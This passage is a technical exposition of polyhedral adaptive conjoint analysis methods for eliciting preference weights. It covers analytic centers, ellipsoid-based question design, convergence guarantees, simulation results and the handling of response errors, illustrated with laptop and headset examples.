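In the 2003 version, respondents compare two profiles and state how strongly they prefer one of them. Suppose the shopper from the running example correctly reports that the battery laptop is better than the speed laptop by 0.45 units of utility. The weights must then satisfy $v_2 - v_1 = 0.45$, so a single answer shrinks the triangle to a line segment. If the shopper also reported that the battery laptop beats the middling laptop by 0.1, the segment would shrink to a point.

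People cannot report the strength of their preferences so precisely. Once there are as many answers as unknown weights, the next answer will almost certainly contradict the earlier ones and leave the set of candidates empty. The 2003 algorithm must then switch to another way of choosing questions, and the estimation must allow for errors in the answers.

In the 2004 version, respondents only make choices. Each answer gives a linear inequality, which carries less information than a rating, but choosing is a more natural task, and supporters of choice-based conjoint analysis argue that this makes the answers more accurate. The set of candidates never becomes empty, because every cut passes through its interior and leaves some candidates on both sides. But this also means that a careless respondent never produces a contradiction that would warn the analyst.

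### From a set of partworths to a pair of products

The choice algorithm begins by finding a center of the current set. Suppose the set consists of all vectors $v$ that satisfy $a_i \cdot v \le b_i$ for $i = 1, \dots, m$. The *slack* of an inequality is $b_i - a_i \cdot v$. It is zero on the corresponding face and grows in proportion to the distance from that face. The *analytic center* is the point with the largest product of slacks, or equivalently

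$$c = \arg\max_v \sum_{i=1}^m \log(b_i - a_i \cdot v).$$

The logarithm falls without limit as a slack approaches zero, so the center never lies on a face. In the starting triangle, the slacks are $v_1$, $v_2$ and $1 - v_1 - v_2$, and their product is largest when all three equal 1/3. In general, a computer finds the center by maximizing a series of quadratic approximations to the sum of logarithms, which is fast enough to do between questions in a web survey.

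Next, the analyst needs the direction in which the set is longest. The longest line segment in a polyhedron joins two of its corners, but with many attributes there are too many corners to check. Toubia and colleagues therefore replace the polyhedron with an ellipsoid of roughly the same shape. Let $s_i = b_i - a_i \cdot c$ be the slacks at the center, and let

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^m \frac{a_i a_i^{\mathsf T}}{s_i^2}.$$

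For a step $d$ away from the center, $d^{\mathsf T} H d$ is the sum of the squared proportional changes in the slacks. The *Sonnevend ellipsoid* contains the points $v$ for which $(v-c)^{\mathsf T} H (v-c)$ is at most some constant. György Sonnevend proved in 1985 that the ellipsoid lies inside the polyhedron if the constant is 1. Wei and colleagues use the constant $m(m-1)$, for which the ellipsoid encloses the polyhedron. The axes of both ellipsoids point in the same directions. The longest axis points in the direction where a step of a given length changes the slacks least, which is the eigenvector of $H$ with the smallest eigenvalue.

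For the starting triangle,

$$H = 9\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 9 in the direction $(1,-1)$ and 27 in the direction $(1,1)$, so the longest axis runs along $(1,-1)$. The line through the center $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ in this direction meets the boundary of the triangle at $(\tfrac23, 0)$ and $(0, \tfrac23)$. With the third weight included, these points are $v^A = (\tfrac23, 0, \tfrac13)$ and $v^B = (0, \tfrac23, \tfrac13)$. They represent two imaginary shoppers who agree about lightness but have opposite views on speed and battery life.

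The analyst still has to turn these two weight vectors into two products. For the first product, the analyst solves

$$x^A \in \arg\max\{\, v^A \cdot x \;:\; x \in \mathcal{X},\ c \cdot x \le D \,\},$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible products, and the same problem with $v^B$ gives $x^B$. In other words, each imaginary shopper buys the best laptop that a budget of $D$ allows, when every feature costs what it is worth at the analytic center. Without the budget, both would choose a laptop that is perfect in every respect.

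If both shoppers spend the whole budget, then $c \cdot x^A = c \cdot x^B = D$, so the cut passes through the analytic center. Each shopper could have afforded the other's laptop, so each likes their own at least as much as the other's. The two weight vectors therefore lie on opposite sides of the cut, unless one of the shoppers is indifferent.

In the starting triangle, every feature costs 1/3. With a budget of 1/3, the shoppers buy the speed laptop and the battery laptop, which are the two options in query 1. The table compares this calculation with the one for query 2, which omits the inequality $v_2 \ge 0$ because the others imply it.

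| | Query 1 | Query 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic center | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) |
| Longest axis in the $(v_1, v_2)$ plane | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Where the axis meets the boundary | (2/3, 0, 1/3) and (0, 2/3, 1/3) | (1/6, 1/6, 2/3) and (1/6, 5/6, 0) |
| Budget | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Products | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) |
| Cut | $v_1 = v_2$ | $v_2 = 1/2$ |

In query 2, the shopper compared the battery laptop with the middling laptop, but the calculation pairs it with a fast, light laptop that has no battery life. Both pairs give the same cut, because the differences in the calculated pair are exactly twice as large on every attribute. In both queries, the cut passes through the analytic center at right angles to the longest axis.

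The cut is not guaranteed to cross the longest axis at a right angle. After query 2, the center is $(\tfrac16, \tfrac23)$ and the longest axis again runs along $(1,-1)$. If speed, battery life and lightness can each take any value from 0 to 1, a budget of 2/3 leads to a query comparing the battery laptop with a laptop that scores $(1, \tfrac12, 1)$. The cut between them is $v_2 = \tfrac23$, which crosses the axis at 45 degrees. If each feature is all or nothing, the only cut that passes through the interior is the one between pure speed and pure lightness, and it crosses the axis at 18 degrees. Wei and colleagues give this lack of control over the angle as one reason the method has no proof of convergence.

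In practice, features come in a few discrete levels, so the shoppers may not be able to spend exactly $D$, and the cut may pass near the center rather than through it. Choosing all-or-nothing features within a budget is a knapsack problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly. Toubia and colleagues draw the budget at random and, if the products are the same, try again up to 30 times. If no budget yields different products, the questionnaire ends.

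Researchers have since extended this approach beyond products. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) uses the same center and ellipsoid to design lotteries, and *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) uses analytic-center cuts for people who distort probabilities.

### Design criteria and larger menus

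Toubia and colleagues designed the algorithm around four criteria. *Nondominance* means that no product should be at least as good as another on every feature and better on some, since everyone would choose it and the analyst would learn nothing. *Feasibility* means that the cut should pass through the current set, so that every possible answer eliminates some candidates. The choice between laptops X and Y fails this test after query 2, because every remaining candidate assigns X a higher utility. The budget problems rule out such questions by placing the two imaginary shoppers on opposite sides of the cut.

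The algorithm only approximately meets the other two criteria, *choice balance* (an even split) and *post-choice symmetry* (a remaining set that is not long and thin).

A respondent may find a choice-balanced question easy even though the analyst is unsure which product they will choose. The products have equal utility only for candidates on the cut, and most candidates lie elsewhere. Toubia and colleagues saw no sign that balanced questions tired their respondents.

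Questionnaires often show four products at a time. For these questions, the analyst takes the two longest axes of the ellipsoid, finds the four points where they meet the boundary, and solves the budget problem for each point. Four products form six pairs, so there are six possible cuts, which divide the set into four convex regions, one for each answer. The regions are about equal in size if the cuts pass near the center.

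In the starting triangle, the second axis adds the points $(0, 0, 1)$ and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$. With all-or-nothing features and a budget of 1/3, the shopper at the first point buys the lightness laptop. The shopper at the second is indifferent between the speed and battery laptops, so one of these appears twice and the menu has only three different products. Choosing the battery laptop from this menu would leave a third of the triangle, compared with half after query 1.

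The analyst can also add inequalities before the first question. If a feature has ordered levels, such as poor, medium and good picture quality, the partworth of good quality must be at least that of medium quality. Choosing a "none of these" option also adds inequalities, because every product on the rejected menu must have lower utility than the products the respondent chose from other menus. Toubia and colleagues worked out this extension but did not test it.

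### Redundant answers and units of measurement

The analytic center depends on the list of inequalities as well as on the shape of the set. After query 1, the inequality $v_2 \ge 0$ is redundant, because $v_2 \ge v_1$ and $v_1 \ge 0$ already imply it. Removing it from the list does not change the triangle, but keeping it adds a fourth slack to the product and moves the center:

| Inequalities on the list | Analytic center $(v_1, v_2)$ | Shares of area on each side of the cut |
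|---|---|---|
| Without $v_2 \ge 0$ | (0.167, 0.500) | 50% and 50% |
| With $v_2 \ge 0$ | (0.158, 0.592) | 32% and 68% |

The longest axis also tilts by 15 degrees, and the shares in the table are for a cut at right angles to it. If the analyst uses the center as an estimate, the weight of battery life rises from 0.50 to 0.59 with no new information. Listing the same inequality many times would push the center arbitrarily close to the corner $(0,1)$. The analytic center therefore has no counterpart to Grünbaum's guarantee for the centroid, which depends only on the set and its dimension.

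This problem matters more as a questionnaire gets longer, because later answers often make earlier ones redundant, as query 2 did with query 1. Toubia and colleagues' program gives every answer its own slack, so an old answer can still shift the center when it no longer bounds the set. An analyst can avoid this by checking each inequality with a linear program and removing those that the others imply.

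The longest axis has a different problem in that it depends on the units of the attributes. Suppose the analyst scores speed from 0 to 0.5 instead of from 0 to 1. Each unit of speed is then worth twice as much to the shopper, so the triangle becomes twice as wide in the speed direction. After query 1, the ellipse was about 1.7 times as long in the battery direction as in the speed direction. With the new units, it is longer in the speed direction. The cut is therefore $v_1 = \tfrac16$ in the original units, and the next question is about speed instead of battery life. The analytic center still represents the same candidate, because changing the units doesn't change any of the slacks.

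Plotting all three weights makes the starting triangle equilateral and its ellipse a circle, so no axis is longest. Toubia and colleagues encountered the same symmetry in their simulations and chose the axis for the first question at random.

In conjoint studies, the units usually depend on the range of levels the researcher tests. The partworth of a low price is larger if the alternative is \$60 than if it is \$30, so a wider price range stretches the set in the price direction and leads to more questions about price. This is reasonable if the range reflects the products customers will actually face, but an arbitrary range makes the choice of questions arbitrary too.

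### Estimates from one person's answers

After the last question, the analyst must pick one vector of partworths. Toubia and colleagues propose using the analytic center of the final set. This *analytic-center estimation* requires no extra work, since the algorithm needs the center anyway, and it uses only the respondent's own answers. Statistically, the analytic center is the most likely candidate if likelihood is measured by the geometric mean of a candidate's distances from the boundaries.

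Hierarchical Bayes combines each respondent's answers with everyone else's. This should help most when people have similar tastes, because the others' answers then give a good first guess about each person. The estimation method can be chosen separately from the questions, so a researcher can ask polyhedral questions and estimate the partworths with hierarchical Bayes.

### Tests of the 2003 method

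*Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation* reports simulations of the version with ratings. When respondents answered few questions, polyhedral questions were best or tied for best under all conditions tested. With many questions, efficient fixed questionnaires did better under some conditions. Analytic-center estimation was promising when tastes varied widely and response errors were small, while hierarchical Bayes was better when tastes were similar and errors were large.

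An earlier version of the paper also compared the method with Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, which relies partly on people's direct ratings of each feature's importance. No method was best in every situation. Polyhedral questions had the most potential when people's comparisons of profiles were more accurate than these direct ratings. Combining polyhedral questions with the estimation procedure of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis improved predictions in many settings.

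A field test followed, with 330 respondents and laptop bags worth about \$100. It checked the estimates against holdout tasks, which are questions set aside for testing, and against the bag each respondent actually chose. The results agreed with the simulations and favored polyhedral questions, and market sales of the bags were also consistent with the predictions.

Predicting which real bag people choose is the more demanding test, because a method could predict answers to further survey questions well and still fail to predict what people take home. But respondents in this test rated the strength of their preferences, so the result does not carry over directly to the 2004 version, which uses a different algorithm and gets less information from each answer.

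### Simulated choices

Toubia and colleagues tested the choice version on simulated respondents, whose true partworths they knew. Each respondent answered 16 questions, each with four profiles described by four features with four levels each. The $4 \times 2^3$ design combined four ways of choosing questions with two levels of response accuracy, two levels of heterogeneity (how much tastes vary between people) and two estimation methods. Each combination had 1,000 respondents.

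The simulated respondents chose according to a logit model, in which mistakes are more common when the profiles have similar utility. If two profiles differed only in one feature, with one profile having its best level and the other its worst, an average respondent would choose the better profile about 73 percent of the time in the low-accuracy condition and more than 99 percent in the high-accuracy condition.

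The simulation compared polyhedral questions with random questions, aggregate customization and an orthogonal design, which is a fixed questionnaire that is efficient if respondents are equally likely to choose any profile. Aggregate customization had an advantage because the simulation gave it a free pretest with as many respondents as the main study. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the estimated partworths, as a fraction of the average size of a partworth. In each cell, the first number is for hierarchical Bayes and the second for analytic-center estimation.

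| Accuracy | Heterogeneity | Random | Orthogonal | Customized | Polyhedral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 0.892 / 1.116 | 0.904 / 0.950 | 0.883 / 0.993 | 0.928 / 0.880 |
| Low | Low | 1.027 / 1.206 | 0.964 / 1.012 | 1.018 / 1.086 | 1.033 / 1.103 |
| High | High | 0.595 / 0.812 | 0.815 / 0.871 | 0.611 / 0.891 | 0.570 / 0.542 |
| High | Low | 0.446 / 0.856 | 0.692 / 0.824 | 0.769 / 1.012 | 0.418 / 0.571 |

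When answers were accurate, polyhedral questions gave the smallest errors with either estimation method. The advantage was large with analytic-center estimation, probably because the questions quickly shrink the set of candidates, which limits how far its center can be from the true utility function. The advantage was much smaller with hierarchical Bayes, where random questions did almost as well.

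The difference was smaller still in predictions of which profile a respondent would like best. When respondents answered accurately and had similar tastes, hierarchical Bayes predicted correctly 76.1 percent of the time with polyhedral questions and 75.0 percent with random questions. When their tastes varied, it predicted correctly 62.6 percent of the time with polyhedral questions, and random and customized questions did about equally well. A company that already uses hierarchical Bayes might therefore gain little from adaptive questions if it only wants to predict choices.

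Polyhedral questions lost their advantage when answers were inaccurate. When respondents had similar tastes, the fixed orthogonal questionnaire gave the smallest errors. When tastes varied, polyhedral questions had the largest error of the four under hierarchical Bayes and the smallest under analytic-center estimation, but the best combinations were too close for the simulation to separate. In an adaptive method, a mistaken answer distorts the estimate and also misdirects later questions. *Ellipsoidal Methods*, a later paper, also finds that the polyhedral method performs poorly when error rates are high. Its ellipsoidal approach and the probabilistic one in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* are both meant to correct this weakness.

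Random questions did better than the orthogonal design in several conditions. Toubia and colleagues point out that an orthogonal design is optimal only if all partworths are zero, so it becomes less efficient as preferences get stronger. Random questions also differ between respondents, and hierarchical Bayes can combine the resulting information about the population.

Information about the population can also improve analytic-center estimates. Toubia and colleagues took a weighted average of each estimate and the population mean, which reduced the errors with polyhedral questions to 0.863, 0.871, 0.510 and 0.403 in the four conditions, in the table's order. These were the lowest errors in every condition, although the first was not significantly lower than those of rival methods. However, the researchers calculated the weights from the true population values and the known size of the errors.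 In a real study they would have to estimate the weights, so these results show the approach's potential rather than its performance in practice.

### The executive-education study

The study for the business school used the choice version in a web survey, where 354 respondents chose among four programs in each question. Of those who started this part of the survey, 95 percent finished it. The school used the results, along with internal discussions, to refocus its 12-month programs on global leadership and on innovation and entrepreneurship, and it decided to add a flexible format.

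The researchers also used the data to check choice balance. If a question with four programs is balanced, the analytic center from the earlier answers should predict the next choice correctly only a quarter of the time. After four questions, for example, the center should fit all four answers and about two of the remaining eight, or half of all 12 answers. The actual percentages followed this pattern closely, with an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.997.

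These figures show little about the accuracy of the estimates. The analytic center necessarily fits every past answer because the set never becomes empty. A respondent who clicked at random would also match about a quarter of the predictions for later questions. Hierarchical Bayes does not have to fit every answer. Its estimates fitted 94 percent of them, but these were the same answers used to estimate the partworths.

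The study could not show whether other questions would have worked better, because the school needed a single questionnaire design for everyone. In the simulations, polyhedral questions had a clear advantage only at the upper end of the scale that sets response accuracy, where the low condition was 0.5 and the high condition was 3.0. The executives averaged 1.5, so the simulations do not show which questions would have worked best for them either.

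## Guaranteed convergence

Even if a person never makes a mistake, the feasible set might not shrink to a point. The cuts could all run lengthwise, like the ones through the thin rectangle, and leave the set almost as long as before. Wei and colleagues point out that the 2004 method doesn't rule out such a sequence of cuts, and they propose a method that they can prove converges.

### Two gaps in the 2004 method

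The 2004 method computes two products and uses whatever cut they produce, so the analyst doesn't control the angle between successive cuts. These cuts can be nearly parallel, and a series of parallel cuts narrows the set in only one direction.

The other gap is that the Sonnevend ellipsoid gives only a loose bound on the set's diameter, although the analyst can use it to choose the direction of a cut. With $m$ inequalities, the ellipsoid that encloses the set is $\sqrt{m(m-1)}$ times as long as the one that fits inside it. This ratio is about 2.4 for the shopper's starting triangle and about 32 after 30 answers, so the bound gets looser as the questionnaire goes on.

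Later versions of the method have the same problem. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* includes a theorem on choice balance, but it only aims for cuts as close as possible to perpendicular to the longest axis. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, from November 2026, proves that the set gets smaller as the number of queries grows, which is weaker than proving that it shrinks to a point.

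To show near-parallel cuts, Wei and colleagues start both methods from a very narrow set. The example comes from the version of their method for gambles, but the unknowns are again three nonnegative numbers that sum to 1. The set is about 0.79 long in the $v_2$ direction and at most 0.02 wide in the $v_1$ direction. The older method's first four cuts are almost parallel, and they all shorten the set in the $v_2$ direction without changing the range of $v_1$. The new method narrows both ranges from the start.

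However, the older method's cuts are sensible here. Halving the length four times would reduce it from 0.79 to 0.05, which is still more than twice the width, so cutting across the long direction is the quickest way to reduce the diameter. Wei and colleagues also tracked the range of utility at three amounts of money. At the amount that depends only on $v_1$, the older method didn't narrow the range during the first four queries, but at the other two it narrowed the range faster than the new method did. After 12 queries there was no significant difference between the methods. Near-parallel cuts would be a serious problem if they ran along the set instead of across it, but the example doesn't show this.

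### Orthogonal cuts through the center of a ball

The new method, which Wei and colleagues call the coordinate-wise polyhedral method, reverses the order of design. The analyst chooses the cuts first and then looks for products that produce them. If $d$ weights are free, each round has four steps:

1. The analyst finds the smallest ball that encloses the feasible set, with center $c$ and radius $r$, and stops if $r$ is small enough.
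2. The analyst chooses $d$ directions at right angles to one another. One option is to start with the longest axis of the smallest ellipsoid that is centered at $c$ and encloses the set.
3. For each direction, the analyst takes the cut through $c$ at right angles to it and solves a set of linear equations for the differences between the two products.
4. The person answers all $d$ queries, and the analyst keeps the part of the set that fits the answers.

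The proof of convergence follows the ball instead of the polyhedron. The $d$ cuts divide the ball into $2^d$ identical pieces, like the quarters of a disc, and the answers select one of them. Place $c$ at the origin and let the selected piece be the one where all coordinates are nonnegative. By symmetry, the smallest ball around this piece has its center at a point $(s, \dots, s)$. The points of the piece farthest from that center are its tips, which lie at distance $r$ along each axis. Their squared distance from the center is

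$$(r-s)^2 + (d-1)s^2 = r^2 - 2rs + ds^2.$$

This is smallest at $s = r/d$, where it equals $r^2(1 - 1/d)$. (The piece also has a corner at the origin, but for $d \ge 2$ that corner is no farther away.) The remaining candidates all lie in the selected piece, so each round multiplies the radius of the enclosing ball by at most $\sqrt{1-1/d}$. If the radius is $r_0$ at the start, then after $k$ rounds

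$$\text{diameter} \le 2r_0\left(1 - \frac1d\right)^{k/2}.$$

The right-hand side goes to zero, so only the true weights can remain in the limit. The argument requires orthogonal cuts through $c$, but works for any choice of orthogonal directions.

### One round on the shopper's triangle

The smallest ball that encloses the starting triangle is a disc centered at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, the midpoint of the longest side, with radius 0.71. Wei and colleagues note that the smallest ellipse around this center is the disc itself, so no axis is longest and the analyst can choose the directions.

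If the analyst chooses the direction of the longest side, the first cut is $v_1 = v_2$, which is query 1 of the running example. The radius falls from 0.71 to 0.5, which is exactly the factor $\sqrt{1/2}$ that the theorem guarantees for two free weights.

The round's other cut must pass through $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ at a right angle to the first, so it is the line $v_1 + v_2 = 1$. This line is already a side of the triangle, so the cut removes nothing. The linear equations give two laptops with the same speed and battery life, one lighter than the other. Since no attribute has a negative weight, the analyst already knows the answer to this comparison.

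The same thing can happen in every later round. Query 1 leaves a triangle of the same shape as the original, so if the analyst again cuts the longest side in half, the orthogonal cut again coincides with a side. The radius is then multiplied by exactly $\sqrt{1/2}$ each round, and half of the queries have answers that are already certain. The analyst can skip those queries without losing the guarantee.

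Other pairs of directions do better. Wei and colleagues use a tilted pair in their own example, which starts from the same triangle. The analyst could also halve each weight's range separately.

| Cuts through $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | Largest radius that can remain |
|---|---|
| $v_1 = v_2$ and $v_1 + v_2 = 1$ | 0.50 |
| Tilted pair used by Wei and colleagues | 0.45 |
| $v_1 = \tfrac12$ and $v_2 = \tfrac12$ | 0.35 |

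Wei and colleagues also use the center of the ball as an estimate of the true weights, because no other point has a smaller worst-case error. In the triangle, the farthest candidate is 0.707 away from the ball's center and 0.745 away from the analytic center. But the ball's center is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, which would mean that lightness doesn't matter to the shopper. The analytic center, with a third of the weight on each attribute, seems a more sensible first guess despite its slightly larger worst-case error.

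### What the guarantee costs

With nine free weights, each round multiplies the radius by at most $\sqrt{8/9}$, or 0.943, so a tenfold reduction can take up to 40 rounds of nine queries, or 360 queries. The counting limit for shrinking a box tenfold in every direction is 30 queries. The table compares these figures for different numbers of weights and includes the simple strategy of halving each weight's range four times.

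| Free weights | Rounds for a tenfold reduction | Queries that the theorem allows for | Queries to halve every range four times | Counting limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 14 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 12 | 36 | 12 | 10 |
| 9 | 40 | 360 | 36 | 30 |
| 17 | 76 | 1,292 | 68 | 57 |

The theorem's query bound grows roughly quadratically with the number of weights, while the query counts in the other two columns grow linearly. Halving the ranges also comes with a guarantee. Each query compares a product that is perfect on one attribute alone with one that scores the same on every attribute, as query 2 did. If the starting set is a box, $d$ such queries halve its diameter whatever the answers are, so an analyst who mainly wants a guarantee can get a much stronger one from this simpler method.

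The bound is a worst case, and Wei and colleagues expect the method to do better in practice. They also acknowledge that the average cut may remove less when the method works in rounds. The analyst fixes all $d$ cuts before hearing any answers, so the later cuts in a round may remove little of the remaining set.

Few questionnaires are long enough for the theorem to guarantee a large reduction in the radius. The business-school study had 17 unknown partworths and used the equivalent of 24 yes-or-no questions, which is enough for one round and guarantees a reduction of only 3 percent.

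The smallest ball can also be hard to find. Computing its radius for a polyhedron described by inequalities is NP-hard, a problem that *Fixed Parameter Complexity and Approximability of Norm Maximization* (2013) covers. Finding the set's longest line segment is hard in much the same way, and the 2004 method avoids doing so by using an ellipsoid. With three or four attributes, a computer can list the set's corners and find the smallest ball around them.

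The proof works for any ball that encloses the set, so the guarantee does not require the smallest one. After a round, the analyst can move the center by $r/d$ in each of the $d$ directions, toward the side the person chose, and multiply the radius by $\sqrt{1-1/d}$. The new ball will contain every remaining candidate. This takes almost no computation, but a tighter ball might allow faster progress.

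Combining two algorithms can also guarantee convergence. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a cutting-plane method that performs well in practice but has no guaranteed limit on the number of queries it needs. The paper adds a "sieving" algorithm that provably converges, and a hybrid of the two that also provably converges and did better in experiments than either one alone. It also proves that any method needs on the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ queries to come within $\epsilon$ of the true utility function, which grows at the same rate as the counting limit.

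### The headset simulation

Wei and colleagues compared their method with the 2004 method on 100 simulated customers for wireless headsets, which vary in price, battery life, comfort and noise cancellation. The four partworths sum to 1, and the partworth of price is negative. The analyst initially knows only that the first three lie between −1 and 1, so the feasible set starts as a cube. The analyst then asks each customer 30 questions in ten rounds of three.

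The new method did better on most measures. The center of its ball had the right sign for every partworth after two queries, and every candidate in the set did after about ten. A firm needs at least the signs to know whether customers want more or less of a feature. The theorem also bounds the number of queries needed to get all the signs right, and the simulated customers needed far fewer. The new method's utility estimates were more accurate on average in most rounds. They were also generally more accurate in the worst case over the feasible set, although the older method did better at round 4.

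Under the new method, the diameter of the set followed the same path for all 100 customers. Under the older method it varied between customers, mostly between the 5th and the 20th query. Wei and colleagues attribute the identical paths to the symmetry of the starting cube. If the cuts run parallel to the cube's faces, each round halves the range of every weight, whatever the customer answers, so the set remains a cube and ten rounds shrink it 1,024-fold in every direction. No method could guarantee more with 30 yes-or-no questions. The theorem alone guarantees only that the radius falls to 13 percent of its original size.

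A cube is thus an unusually favorable starting point for the new method. An analyst who used the fact that people dislike high prices would start from a different shape. The customers were also easy to question because they never made mistakes. Their tastes were nearly the same, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 for each of the first three partworths.

The researchers then used the feasible sets to choose prices. In their example, a firm sells a new headset that has a longer battery life and better noise cancellation than a competitor's, but is less comfortable. The competitor charges 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. A customer with average partworths would buy the new headset at any price up to about 0.77. The firm doesn't know the partworths, so it charges the highest price at which its headset has the higher utility under every remaining candidate. This price is too low at first and rises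 as the set shrinks. Under both methods, it approached the customer's true limit. For the same number of queries, the new method generally came closer, and its results varied less between customers.

### Whether people can judge the prescribed products

Many pairs of products give the same cut, because the analyst can add the same features to both or scale the differences between them. Wei and colleagues suggest choosing a pair whose attribute values are within a realistic range, with as many of them as possible set to zero. They admit that this can make the choice harder. Two products with no features in common are simple to describe but may be hard to compare, and round numbers are easier to judge than the decimal values found in real products.

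In one query from the triangle example, the shopper would choose between a laptop with scores of $(0, 1, 0)$ and one with scores of $(0.08, 0.92, 0.7)$. The second laptop has slightly less battery life but is slightly faster and much lighter. A person could probably answer this, but no manufacturer is likely to sell either machine. With ten attributes, a prescribed pair will usually differ on all ten, which is a lot to weigh up. Scaling the differences down makes the products look more realistic but also more alike, so the shopper is more likely to make mistakes.

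Features that come in a few fixed levels cause a more basic problem, because most of the prescribed cuts then don't correspond to any pair of products. Suppose speed, battery life and lightness are each all or nothing. Only six cuts are possible if we ignore pairs in which one laptop is at least as good on every feature. Three of them are where two weights are equal, and the other three are where one weight equals $\tfrac12$. After the shopper has answered all six questions, the remaining set is a triangle with corners $(0, 1)$, $(0, \tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac14, \tfrac12)$. Its diameter is 0.56, and no further choice between two such laptops can reduce it.

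## Wrong answers

The polyhedral method and its provably convergent successor delete every candidate that contradicts an answer, which is safe only if every answer is correct. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people who face the same risky choice again choose the same option only about 75 to 85 percent of the time. If mistakes are independent and equally likely on every question, this implies that people get 8 to 15 percent of answers wrong and have only a 15 to 36 percent chance of answering 12 questions without a mistake.

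### One mistake in the laptop example

Suppose the shopper answers query 1 correctly but slips on query 2 and picks the middling laptop, although the battery laptop is better by 0.1. The analyst then keeps the wrong half of the set:

| | Correct answer to query 2 | Wrong answer to query 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New inequality | $v_2 \ge 1/2$ | $v_2 \le 1/2$ |
| Corners $(v_1, v_2)$ | (0, 1/2), (0, 1), (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 0), (0, 1/2), (1/2, 1/2) |
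| Weights at the analytic center | (0.17, 0.67, 0.17) | (0.17, 0.33, 0.50) |
| Better laptop at the center | X, by 0.22 | Y, by 0.05 |
| Next cut | $v_2 = 2/3$ | $v_3 = 1/2$ |

The true weights, $(0.15, 0.6, 0.25)$, are no longer in the set. The new center puts half the weight on lightness and gives laptop Y a higher utility than X, although the shopper's true utility is 0.165 higher for X.

The mistake also leads the polyhedral method to ask a poor question next. It compares the lightness laptop $(0,0,1)$ with a heavy one that is otherwise perfect, $(1,1,0)$, to find out whether lightness has more than half the weight. A correct answer to query 2 would have made this question unnecessary by showing that battery life has at least half the weight, which leaves at most half for lightness.

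Further questions cannot correct the error, because later cuts only divide the remaining set. The estimated weight of battery life can therefore never rise above 0.5. In *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires* (2008), Abernethy, Evgeniou and colleagues simulated 500 respondents with a low error rate and found that the polyhedral estimates stopped improving after a few of the 16 questions. When they removed response errors completely, the estimates converged to the true partworths.

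### Why balanced questions invite mistakes

Most research on response errors uses the logit model, in which the chance of choosing option A over option B depends on the difference in utility:

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k\,(u(A) - u(B))}}.$$

The model follows from assuming that a person adds random noise to each option's utility and picks the option with the larger sum. The noise has a Gumbel distribution, which resembles a normal distribution with slightly heavier tails. A larger $k$ means more accurate answers.

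With $k = 10$, the shopper would get query 1 wrong about 1 percent of the time, because the two laptops differ in utility by 0.45. In query 2 the difference is only 0.1, and the error rate is 27 percent. The polyhedral method is designed to pair products with about equal utility under its current estimate, so it favors close comparisons like query 2.

This might suggest asking lopsided questions instead. The table compares three possible questions after query 1, averaging over all the remaining candidates and again taking $k = 10$. The last column gives the information the analyst can expect from the answer. A correct answer to an even split would give 1 bit.

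| Question | Cut | Split of the area | Average chance of a mistake | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery laptop or one that scores 0.8 on everything | $v_2 = 0.8$ | 8–92 | 11% | 0.19 bits |
| Battery laptop or middling laptop | $v_2 = 0.5$ | 50–50 | 21% | 0.36 bits |
| Battery laptop or fast, light laptop $(1,0,1)$ | $v_2 = 0.5$ | 50–50 | 12% | 0.60 bits |

The lopsided question halves the number of mistakes, but it also halves the information, because the analyst could have predicted most of the answers. The third question is much better than the other two. It has the same cut as the second, but its products differ by twice as much on every attribute, so the difference in utility is twice as large for the same shopper.

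An analyst who worries about mistakes should therefore make the products more different before giving up on balance. Real attributes have a limited range, though, and the logit model ignores the effort of comparing two products that differ in every respect. According to *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, the most informative questions under a logit model are close to balanced, but not perfectly so.

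Balanced questions are still worth asking when people make mistakes, but the analyst cannot assume the answers are correct. Researchers have proposed several ways to use an answer without trusting it completely.

### A chance of error for every answer

Toubia, Hauser and Garcia observe that the polyhedral method amounts to Bayes' rule with a uniform prior and no errors. They keep the geometry but assume that a person picks the best of $J$ products with a fixed probability $\alpha'$ and otherwise picks one of the others at random.

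If $\alpha' = 0.9$ and each question offers two products, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of every candidate that fits the answer by 0.9 and that of every other candidate by 0.1, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The table applies this to the shopper's mistake on query 2, after which the analyst repeats the question twice and gets the correct answer both times.

| Region | After the mistake | After one correct repeat | After two correct repeats |
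|---|---|---|---|
| $v_2 \ge 1/2$ (contains the true weights) | 8% | 45% | 88% |
| $v_1 \le v_2 \le 1/2$ | 75% | 45% | 10% |
| $v_2 < v_1$ | 17% | 10% | 2% |

The polyhedral method would have put 100 percent on the second region after the mistake and left it there. Here the first correct repeat cancels the mistake, and a second correct repeat gives the probabilities that a correct answer would have given originally. The calculation assumes that the shopper's mistakes are independent, but someone who misunderstands what "battery life" means will make the same mistake each time.

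The resulting distribution is a mixture of uniform distributions over polyhedra. After one balanced question with $\alpha' = 0.9$, it puts 80 percent of its weight on a uniform distribution over the half of the set that fits the answer and 20 percent on a uniform distribution over the whole set. This is what the analyst would believe if the person answered correctly 80 percent of the time and clicked at random otherwise. After $q$ questions there are $2^q$ ways to choose which answers to trust. Each choice defines a polyhedron, whose weight depends on the number of trusted answers.

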